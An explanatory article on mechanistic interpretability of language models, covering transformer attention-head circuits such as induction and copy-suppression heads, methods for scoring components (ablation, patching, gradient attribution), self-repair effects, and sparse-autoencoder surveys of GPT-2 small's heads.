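# Explaining a whole language model through its attention heads and its training data

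## What would it mean to explain a whole language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. It produces an essay or a page of code by repeatedly adding one of the likelier fragments to the text and running again. Training adjusts the network's weights (billions of numbers, in a large model) until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, so no programmer writes the rules behind the probabilities. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect them all and redo the arithmetic behind any output, but it is much harder to work out what that arithmetic does. Interpretability is the field that attempts this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, as an effort to understand the computational mechanisms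 behind what neural networks can do.

### Local and global explanation

GPT-2 small, a modestly sized language model from 2019, assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A local explanation accounts for that one output. The simplest kind scores each word of the prompt by its effect on the output. Here, we would expect high scores for the names and a low score for "store".

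A global explanation describes how the model behaves or computes across its inputs in general. For example, GPT-2 small contains components that respond to a repeated pattern in a text by making the model more likely to continue it, whatever words the pattern contains. This claim applies to text in general, so anyone can test it on new sentences.

Much work falls between explaining a single output and explaining the whole model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes a family of Mary-and-John sentences, which they generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their account covers many outputs but doesn't explain how the model handles a recipe or a line of code. Reviewers still class it as global. The term therefore describes the kind of question being asked, and a global explanation may cover only part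 of the model.

The most convenient overview of attempts to explain language models is *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), by Singh, Inala and colleagues at Microsoft Research. It divides the work into local and global explanation and finds the same themes in both.

| Theme | Explaining one output | Explaining the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each piece of the input | A score for each internal part, such as an attention head |
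| Natural language | A written account of why the model gave this answer | A written summary of what an internal part does |
| Decomposing the reasoning | Intermediate steps that the model writes out before its answer | An account of how several parts carry out a procedure together |
| Data | Documents that the model retrieves before it answers | An estimate of which training data shaped the model |

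The right-hand column holds the four kinds of global explanation: attribution to internals, head summaries, algorithmic understanding and data influence. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) list the same four when they describe the scheme in *Explainability of Large Language Models*. A later version of the review, submitted anonymously to a journal as *Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, replaces "local" and "global" with "instance-level" and "model-level" without changing the meaning.

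Three attention heads (components that move information between words) near the end of GPT-2 small illustrate how the four differ. Wang and colleagues found that these heads strongly affect the model's choice between "Mary" and "John". Attribution gives only a number for each head's effect. A head summary adds that these heads copy names. Algorithmic understanding adds how other heads influence which name they copy. Those other heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and their output turns the copying heads away from "John", which leaves "Mary". Wang and colleagues did not investigate which training texts gave rise to heads like these, which would be a question of data influence.

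Singh and colleagues point out that global methods generally need the model's weights, so outsiders can't use them on a model such as GPT-4, which they can reach only by sending and receiving text. Measuring data influence requires the training data as well as the weights, and developers often keep that data private. These limits have pushed researchers towards small or openly released models. Singh and colleagues reserve the term "large language model" for networks with tens to hundreds of billions of parameters (the weights and other numbers set during training), and GPT-2 small is far smaller than that. A result about GPT-2 small may hold for a model a thousand times its size, but this has to be tested.

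Their review also covers probing, which falls outside the four headings. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recover some property, such as the grammar of a sentence, from the model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not whether the model uses it, so probing alone does not explain how a model works.

### The parts of a transformer

All these models are transformers, and much of the later work on attention heads uses the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic study (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

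A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in that study). A less common name such as "Ralph" is often a single token after a space, but it splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where no space precedes it. A table called the embedding then maps each token to a learned vector, a list of numbers that is the starting state of the residual stream at that token's position.

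At any depth, the residual stream is a vector equal to the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result back. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The stream itself does no processing, so what one layer writes persists until another layer cancels it, and a component near the end can read what a component near the beginning wrote.

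Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An MLP layer takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the neurons, which typically outnumber the stream's dimensions four to one. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They work on each position separately, so only the attention layers can carry information from one token to another.

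After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the current position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 Mary-and-John sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

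Each attention layer consists of several heads, 12 in each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They run side by side, and the layer's output is exactly the sum of theirs, so it makes sense to study a head as a unit. Four learned matrices, Q, K, V and O, define a head. Call the position that receives information i and the position that supplies it j, where j is either an earlier position or i itself. The head then computes three things:

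sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √m

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ), with l running over all positions up to i

hᵢ = O (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, each with d numbers, and m is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. Q, K and V shrink a vector from d numbers to m, and O expands it back to d. The vector Q xᵢ is the "query" and K xⱼ is the "key". Their dot product gives the raw score sᵢⱼ, and dividing by √m keeps scores from growing with the width of the head. The softmax in the second line turns the scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when that position has a large weight. The last line takes the weighted sum of the "value" vectors V xⱼ, and the head adds the result, hᵢ, to the stream at position i.

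Elhage and colleagues noticed that the four matrices matter only through two products. Substitute the first line into itself and the score becomes xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ / √m; rearrange the last and the output becomes Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ. The product QᵀK is the QK circuit, and it settles which positions the head attends to. The product OV is the OV circuit, and it settles what the head writes once it has attended. Nothing else about the head remains to be described. The separation is clean in this sense: if two positions attend equally to the same earlier token, that token contributes the same vector to both, however different the reasons for the attention. (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, a step called layer normalisation. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations, on the ground that one can mostly fold it into the neighbouring weights.)

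The vectors are hard to interpret. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews one explanation, superposition, in which a network that has more properties to represent than neurons spreads each property over several neurons. Others argue that random starting values and noise in training would produce mixed neurons even in a network with enough neurons for every property. Whatever the cause, many researchers now look instead for features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that stand for recognisable properties of the text. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that computes a long list of strengths from an internal vector, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions multiplied by those strengths. Its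 training penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many directions at once. In a 2023 experiment that Zhao and colleagues describe, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, and the larger SAEs divided the features more finely. The list of features therefore depends in part on the size of the SAE, which is a reason for some caution.

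### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

The best-understood mechanism in transformers uses two attention heads in different layers to complete patterns of the form "A B ... A" with B. Elhage and colleagues worked it out in models with two attention layers and no MLP layers.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". The current token is "cat", at position 9, and the earlier "cat" was followed by "sat".

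| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The | cat |
| Copied in from the previous position | – | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat | . | The |

A previous-token head, in the earlier layer, produces the bottom row. Its QK circuit matches on position, not content, so every position attends to the one just before it. Its OV circuit reads the previous token's identity and writes it into the current position's stream, in dimensions that do not interfere with the current token's identity. After this step, the stream at position 3 encodes both that the token is "sat" and that the token before it was "cat".

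At position 9, the induction head in the later layer forms its query from the current token, "cat". Its keys come from the bottom row of the table, and the QK circuit gives a high score where the query and key represent the same token. Position 3 is the only match, so the head attends there. The OV circuit then reads the middle row at position 3, which holds "sat", and writes a vector that raises the logit for "sat". If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and adds almost nothing.

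The induction head attends to the token just after the earlier "cat", rather than to "cat" itself. It can do so only because the previous-token head has already written information about "cat" at that position. This is why models with a single attention layer do not form induction heads. Reading heads in isolation can therefore mislead, because a plot of the induction head's attention shows where it attends but not how the previous-token head made that possible.

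The rule does not depend on what A and B are, which made a severe test possible. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so knowing which words usually follow which could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right places. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this test into a definition. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared (prefix matching), and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). This defines the head by what it does, so a model could in principle meet the definition by some other mechanism.

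Real cases are also less tidy than the table, and the pair in the example is the minimal version. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Induction heads attracted so much interest because of in-context learning, a model's ability to improve at a task from examples or patterns in the prompt, without any change to its weights. People measure it in two ways. One is to put a few solved examples of a task, such as additions or translations, in the prompt and test whether the model solves the next one. The other, which Olsson and colleagues used, is to measure how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. Their score is the average loss (the size of the prediction error) at the 500th token minus the average loss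 at the 50th, so a more negative score means more learning from context.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of the in-context learning in large models. The paper rates its evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers. For large models the evidence is correlational, and the paper acknowledges that something else could explain it. The mechanism itself is about as well established as anything in the field, but the claim about how much it explains in large models is still a hypothesis.

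### Coverage, faithfulness and length

An explanation of a whole language model should account for a large share of the model, match what the model computes, and be short enough for a person to understand.

To say how much of a model has been explained, one must first choose whether to count components, inputs or performance. The Mary-and-John account involves 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, but it applies only to sentences from 15 templates, a tiny fraction of what people write. The MLP layers hold two-thirds of the parameters, so a perfect description of every head would still leave out most of the model. Elhage and colleagues think the problem is worse than this, because many heads interact with MLP layers and can be fully understood only together with them.

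Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the model's actual computation. Wang and colleagues used the term for a narrower test. They kept the components in their explanation, replaced the output of every other attention head with an average, and checked whether what remained could do the task as well as the whole model. They added two criteria, completeness (the explanation leaves out nothing the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing unnecessary). An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. For example, GPT-2 small has backup heads that start copying names only when the usual ones are disabled. An explanation without the backups could match the model's performance and still be wrong about what happens when a part fails. Their own circuit, which included the backups, did better than a cruder one that also matched the model's performance,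 but it did not pass their hardest tests. Equal performance is also weak evidence that an explanation matches the model's computation, since two programs can give the same answers by different steps.

It also doesn't help much to ask people whether an explanation seems right. Singh and colleagues argue that a highly rated explanation may not benefit the people who use it. They define interpretation as the extraction of relevant knowledge, where relevance depends on the problem and the audience. How long an explanation should be depends on them too. An engineer looking for a fault can use a longer explanation than a doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction.

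A description can easily meet two of these standards by giving up the third. A printout of all the weights, with instructions for multiplying them, covers every component and every input, and it is faithful because it is the model, but it explains nothing. The statement "the model predicts the next token from the previous ones" is short, true and applicable to every input, but it covers none of the performance because nobody could derive a single prediction from it. The description of an induction head is short, and it is accurate on repeated text, but most text does not repeat something from a few lines earlier.

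Elhage and colleagues ran into the same conflict with the simplest transformer that has attention, a single attention layer with no MLPs. They could rewrite that model exactly as a set of tables, which leaves no mystery about its algorithm. For each head, one table shows how strongly any token attends to any other, and a second shows how an attended token changes the logit of every possible next token. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so 12 heads with two tables each have 60 billion. The researchers compared their understanding to that of someone who knows what it means to query a large database but can't hold its contents in their head. Their short summary is that 10 of the 12 heads mostly copy tokens from earlier in the text, which leaves out which tokens a given head copies and when.

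## Which parts of the model does its output depend on?

Nobody can read tables with 60 billion entries, so researchers usually begin by finding which parts of a model to examine closely. Component attribution scores each part by how much it contributes to an output, or to performance over many outputs. Several methods exist, and they can give very different scores for the same head on the same sentence, mostly because they measure different things.

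### Four ways to score a component

Direct logit attribution measures how much a component itself adds to a token's score. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit of "Mary" would split exactly into one term per component, if it were not for layer normalisation, which first divides the final vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deal with this by holding S at the value it took on the text in question. The direct effect of a component on token t is then

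DE = (uₜ · c) / S

where c is the vector the component wrote at the last position and uₜ is the row of the final matrix that belongs to token t. Subtracting the direct effect on "John" from the direct effect on "Mary" gives the component's contribution to the lead of one name over the other.

A single run of the model gives this score for every component, so direct attribution takes very little compute. But it leaves out any contribution that passes through another component. In the "cat sat" example, it doesn't count what the previous-token head writes at position 3, because that affects the prediction only through the induction head.

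Ablation measures how a model's output changes when a component's contribution is removed. The researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with the component's output replaced, lets the later layers recompute, and compares the two results. In zero ablation the replacement is a vector of zeros. In mean ablation it is the component's average output over some set of texts. The choice matters because a head may write much the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on that constant. Zero ablation removes the constant too, while mean ablation removes only what varies from text to text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that mean ablation is less likely to put the model into an internal state that never occurs in normal operation.

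Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. For example, changing the giver from John to Mary in the sentence about the drink makes "John" the right ending instead of "Mary". Researchers run the model on the changed sentence and save the output of one head. They then run the original sentence, insert the saved output at the same place, and let the later layers run as usual. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrinks or reverses, the head carries information that affects the choice of name. If the lead doesn't change, the head may still help the model recognise that a name should come next, since that is true of both sentences. The choice of the second prompt therefore limits what the experiment can detect. Wang and colleagues used patching to find the heads in their Mary-and-John account.

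Researchers use the terms "patching" and "ablation" a little loosely. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes patching, which substitutes an activation, from ablation, which removes a component. But many researchers now ablate a head by patching in its output from an unrelated text, which is called resample ablation.

Ablation and patching need at least one extra run per component, and a multilingual model such as Aya-23-8B has 1,024 heads. Gradient methods estimate the effect of removing every head from one forward pass and one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how the loss would respond to a small change in any number inside the network. Imagine a dial ξ on each head that multiplies its output and normally stands at 1. Removing the head means turning its dial to 0. If the loss L changed at a constant rate as the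 dial turned, the slope at 1 would give the whole effect:

L(ξ = 0) − L(ξ = 1) ≈ −∂L/∂ξ

The backward pass computes this slope for every head at once. The estimate can be inaccurate because it assumes a constant rate of change. The slope at 1 describes the effect of weakening the head slightly, and later layers may respond quite differently when the head is removed entirely.

### The pruning studies of 2019

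Two studies from 2019 prompted much of the interest in scoring heads. They used translation models, in which an encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation, and BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Both designs are older than those of today's chatbots.

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, zeroed one attention head at a time in a trained English-to-French model. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations out of 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it. They then removed all but the best head from a single layer. This did little harm in most layers, but in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence, it lowered the score by more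 than 13 points.

To test how many heads a model can lose at once, Michel and colleagues removed them cumulatively from the whole model, starting with those that had the lowest gradient scores. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance noticeably suffered, and beyond that it dropped sharply. Redundancy probably explains why removing many heads does so much harm when removing most of them individually does little. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. A head can therefore seem unimportant whenever it is removed alone and still belong to a group the model needs.

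In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned much further with a different method. They attached a gate to each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian model, added a penalty for open gates, and kept training the encoder so that it could adapt. The gates on 38 heads closed, and the model lost only 0.15 BLEU. In a model trained on film subtitles, they could remove 44 of the 48 heads with a loss of 0.25 BLEU. Heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object, tended to be pruned last.

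Voita and colleagues kept training the model as they pruned it, and the remaining heads took over some functions of the removed ones, so heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations too. The experiment therefore shows that ten encoder heads can be enough after retraining, but not that the original model used only ten. As one would expect, Voita and colleagues could prune more than Michel and colleagues, who did no retraining.

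### When the rest of the model makes up the loss

A model can also respond to a missing head within the same run, without retraining. Suppose the correct token's logit is 2.0 higher than the next-highest logit. Head A adds 2.0 to this lead, head B adds 0.5, and the rest of the model subtracts 0.5. Suppose also that head B contributes more when head A is absent.

| Contribution to the lead | Intact model | Head A removed |
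|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.0 | 0 |
| Head B | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Everything else | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Lead of the correct token | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Ablation gives head A a score of 0.8, the amount by which removing A lowered the lead. Direct attribution gives it 2.0, the amount A itself added to the lead. Both figures are correct. Rushing and Nanda call the gap self-repair, and compute it as the change in the output minus the change in the removed head's own direct effect. Here that is −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2, the amount by which B's contribution rose.

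McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this on a large scale in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one whole layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation gave smaller scores than direct attribution. One would expect larger scores, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also break later layers that rely on it.

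McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to how later layers responded. In their examples, removing one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more, which gave the Hydra effect its name. Late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less when the attention layer that had promoted that token was missing. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Early layers, by contrast, had almost no direct effect but a large effect when ablated, as expected of layers whose output mainly feeds other layers.

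Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout disables random parts of a network during training, so it would plausibly lead to heads that can take over for others. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still showed the effect.

Removing an entire layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore resample-ablated single heads on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, a small open model. Models from several families partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. The compensation was erratic even for the same head, and could be negligible on one token but exceed the head's whole contribution on another, in which case the model did better without the head.

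Part of this compensation comes from the final normalisation. Pythia models compensated for the loss of some heads in the last layer, where no later attention or MLP layer could respond and only the final normalisation remained. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so the model divides by a smaller S and every remaining contribution grows. If S falls by about 2% and the correct token's logit was 15, the logit gains roughly 0.3, which would cancel most of the loss from removing a head that had added 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough indication.

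Rushing and Nanda also found individual neurons that subtract part of what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No other component has taken over the head's function in this case, so "repair" is a somewhat misleading word. Rushing and Nanda came to suspect that much of the effect is a by-product of putting the model into states it never encountered in training.

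This problem probably does limited damage to research that uses ablation only to list the important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they stay near the top even if ablation considerably understates their importance. The list is less reliable for borderline components, because a head with many substitutes can drop off while a weaker head without substitutes stays on.

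### Gradient scores in recent models

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed to reduce the compute needed to score heads, so that larger models and more tasks can be studied. In *Focusing on Language*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that matter to particular languages in three multilingual models, including Aya-23-8B. They ran each model forward and backward over Wikipedia text in one language at a time and computed the slope of the loss with respect to each head's dial. Michel and colleagues had averaged the absolute value of this slope, which gives high scores to harmful heads as well as helpful ones. Liu and colleagues counted only the cases in which turning the head up would reduce the loss.

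They then disabled the top 2% of heads for each language, excluding those that scored highly for every language. In Aya-23-8B, this raised perplexity on Chinese text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 8.66 to 14.1, while disabling the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.94. For almost every language, perplexity rose most when that language's own heads were disabled. Disabling the heads together also partly avoids the problem of redundant heads compensating for one another. However, a random selection is a weak baseline. Beating it shows that the ranking contains information about which heads matter, but doesn't show whether the thirtieth head on the list matters more than the sixtieth.

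About 1% of the attention heads in Aya-23-8B scored highly in all the languages tested. Disabling these heads lowered the average quality score of the model's news summaries from 78.5 to 66.2, while disabling random heads lowered it only to 77.7. The effect still varied by language, with the score falling by 20 points for Indonesian and by less than 2 for Hindi.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (September 2026), Maka, Semerci and colleagues used gradients more cautiously, to decide which experiments were worth running. They studied translation choices that depend on context. For example, whether the English "it" should become "er", "sie" or "es" in German depends on the grammatical gender of a noun that may be several sentences back. They gave a model translations that differed in one word and counted it correct if it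 assigned the highest probability to the right one.

Maka and colleagues force a head to direct 99% of its attention from one token to another, for example from the German pronoun to the noun it refers to, and measure the change in accuracy. Trying this for every head and every pair of tokens takes thousands of runs even for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. So they first computed gradients on the attention weights, and for most tasks ran the intervention only on the top 3% of combinations of head and token pair. This cut the computation by more than 96% and let them cover 50 combinations of model, language and linguistic problem. Unlike ablation, the intervention reveals heads that would help if they attended more, even if the model makes little use of them now.

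How well the filter worked depended on the loss. Running the full set of interventions on the pronoun task for EuroLLM 1.7B showed which combinations improved accuracy, so the gradient rankings could be checked against those results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ordinary training loss on the correct word scored 0.005. A loss that compared the correct word with the strongest alternative, and ignored examples the model already got right, scored 0.54. A likely reason is that a head can raise the probability of the correct pronoun while raising the others just as much, which lowers the ordinary loss without changing which pronoun is most probable. The difference was smaller elsewhere. For a Qwen model on a task involving auxiliary verbs, the ordinary loss scored 0.36 and the best other loss scored 0.52.

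### Why the rankings change

The choice of metric matters in ablation as well. In the example with heads A and B, removing A reduces the correct token's lead by 0.8 logits. If the two leading tokens were the only candidates, the probability of the correct one would fall from 88% to 77%. Accuracy would not change, because the correct token would still rank first, so a researcher who measured accuracy would give head A a score of zero. Maka and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried their method on Mary-and-John sentences. EuroLLM 1.7B already completed 99.9% of them correctly, which left almost no room for accuracy to improve, so they measured the difference in logits between the names instead. By that measure, redirecting one head increased the correct name's lead by more than 57%.

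The baseline, meaning whatever replaces the component's output, can even reverse the sign of a score. Rushing and Nanda ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M in three ways. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head had been supporting that token, because it shrank the final vector so much that normalisation more than made up for the loss. They therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest holding the normalisation fixed. Mean ablation can hide a head's effect. An average over only Mary-and-John sentences still contains whatever those sentences have in common, so a head that supplies it will seem to have no effect. An average over general text would reveal its effect.

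Which heads matter also depends on the prompts. Michel and colleagues repeated their one-head ablations on a second dataset for each model, chosen to differ from the first, and the effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5 between the two. The most important heads tended to be important on both datasets, but a correlation of that size allows the ranking of the other heads to change considerably. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a clearer example. Rushing and Nanda report that on a wider range of text, these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is disabled. "Backup" therefore describes how they behave on the Mary-and-John sentences, not a fixed property of the heads.

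An importance score also doesn't show what a head does. In the example, head A could add the same 2.0 by copying a name from earlier in the sentence, completing a repeated phrase or favouring common words. Voita and colleagues could describe their surviving heads only because they had separately checked which words each one attended to. The Chinese heads in Aya-23-8B may deal with grammar, vocabulary or the way Chinese text splits into tokens, and the rise in perplexity would look much the same in each case.

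Attention patterns alone don't show which heads the output depends on, because a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the output. When EuroLLM 1.7B must choose a translated pronoun, one of its heads attends heavily to the English pronoun. Maka and colleagues set that attention to a series of values between 1% and 99% and found no significant change in accuracy. They suspect that this head is dispensable because other heads attend to similar positions. Some other heads improved accuracy when made to attend to several kinds of token, across languages and linguistic problems, which makes it even harder to infer a single function from a high attention score.

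### What an average gains and what it hides

Researchers average a head's scores over many texts to support a claim about the model in general. A broader corpus makes the result less dependent on one odd choice of prompts. Averaging also removes a lot of noise. When Maka and colleagues varied the attention of selected heads step by step, the gradients for individual examples fluctuated and even changed sign, while the gradients averaged over the dataset moved steadily in one direction. Resample ablation benefits from averaging too, because its result depends on which unrelated text supplies the replacement.

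Averaging over tokens makes specialised heads look unimportant. Suppose a head adds 2.0 logits to the correct token on 2% of tokens and nothing on the rest. Its average is 0.04, the same as that of a head that adds a barely detectable 0.04 on every token. A ranking by averages puts the two level, even though the first may be the only head that does something the model needs and the second may be close to irrelevant. A head that helps on half of all tokens and does equal harm on the other half averages zero. Taking absolute values, which Michel and colleagues found crucial for their gradient scores, prevents that cancellation but discards whether the head helped or harmed.

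Self-repair averages are misleading in a similar way. An average of 50% compensation could mean that half of a head's effect is compensated for on every token, or all of it on some tokens and none on others. Rushing and Nanda's data look much more like the second case. They often average over only the 2% of tokens on which a head's direct effect is largest. This is a sensible compromise, since averaging over all tokens can hide the effects of specialised heads. But it selects the tokens where the head was most successful, so the result is little guide to the other 98%.

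## What does an attention head do across ordinary text?

Researchers have to examine a head on many different texts to find out what it does. Most descriptions of heads come from narrow tasks such as the Mary-and-John sentences, and a head may behave quite differently on other text.

### A survey of all 144 heads

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to describe every head in GPT-2 small. They trained one SAE for each of the 12 layers. Its input was the output of all the layer's heads placed side by side, taken just before the matrix O expands it to the width of the residual stream. Each head supplies 64 numbers, so the SAE works with 768 numbers at a time, and each feature direction has 768 numbers too. The first 64 belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. Comparing the lengths of these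 slices gives an estimate of how much each head contributes to a feature:

pᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

Here dᵢₖ is the slice of feature i that belongs to head k, double bars mean a vector's length, and j runs over the 12 heads of the layer. A feature spread evenly over the layer scores 1/12, or about 0.08, for every head. If one head's slice has length 0.9 and the other eleven slices each have length 0.13, that head scores 0.39.

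For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the highest scores. For each feature, an annotator looked at the texts where it was most active, the earlier tokens that activated it, and the next tokens it made more likely. If the ten features had a common theme, that theme became the description of the head.

The themes changed with depth. In layers 0 to 3, most features concerned particular words or pairs of words. The top six features of head 0.1, for instance, all responded to variants of "of". (Researchers number layers and heads from 0, so head 0.1 is the second head in the first layer.) Layers 4 to 9 had more features for concepts and grammatical constructions. Head 8.5 dealt with pairings such as "either A or B", and head 7.9 with phrases that give reasons, such as "just because". Apart from their induction heads, layers 5 and 6 were hard to interpret. In the last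 layer, features again mostly concerned small grammatical adjustments and common word pairs.

Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related features. In 8 of the other 130, all but one or two features were related. Another 4 had two clear themes, and the remaining 118 were more mixed. Kissane and colleagues inferred that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic, meaning they have at least two unrelated roles.

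They checked one case without SAEs. Head 10.2's features suggested that it copies digits from earlier in the text (the 8 in "Image 2/8", when the model reaches "Image 5/") and also completes web addresses. They wrote a set of artificial texts for each task, removed each head in layer 10 in turn, and measured how much the loss rose. Removing head 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

Kissane and colleagues offer the 90% figure as a lower bound, because one unrelated feature rules out a single role, while ten related features may only reflect the most prominent of several roles. But the count also depends on which features the annotator treated as related. All ten features of head 5.10 promote words that suit the topic of the text. The annotator called this head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, though one could equally call it a general topic head. With broader categories,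 fewer heads would count as polysemantic, so the figure is a lower bound only if one accepts the annotator's categories.

The descriptions are rough. Kissane and colleagues randomly sampled only 30 features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable. The method selects features that depend mostly on one head, so it misses what several heads do jointly. It also doesn't explain the QK circuits, so we learn what a head tends to write but not why it attends where it does.

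Even so, the survey helped explain why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of head 5.1 were active mainly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while those of head 5.5 needed only one matching token. To test this difference, Kissane and colleagues took real examples with a longer match and replaced one of the earlier matching tokens, so that only a single token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43.

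### One head with one main role

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small in much greater detail. They concluded that it has one main role across the whole range of the model's training text.

Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will come again, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for other words, including "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. The head often also suppresses closely related words, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

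Researchers sampled cases from the 5% of tokens on which the head most reduced the model's loss. In about 80% of them, an earlier word met three conditions: it was among the model's ten most likely predictions before the head acted, it was one of the two words the head attended to most, and it was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

Their headline result is that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's impact. To calculate this, they compared the real head with a stripped-down version that can do nothing except suppress copies. The stripped-down head keeps the contribution of an earlier token only if that token is among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts at that point. Even then, it keeps only the part that lowers the token's own logit. Averages replace everything else. The formula is

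effect explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(no head)

where D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero when they are identical. "No head" means that an average replaces the head's direct contribution to the output. Over a large sample of web text, the stripped-down head disturbed the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the head did, which leaves 76.9%.

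This is an unusually strong result for a description of one head on general text, but the stripped-down head still uses the real head's attention weights. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether anyone could predict from the description how strongly the head will act. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when or how strongly it acts. In a harder test, they recomputed the attention from how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token. This recovered only 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments such as grouping related words.

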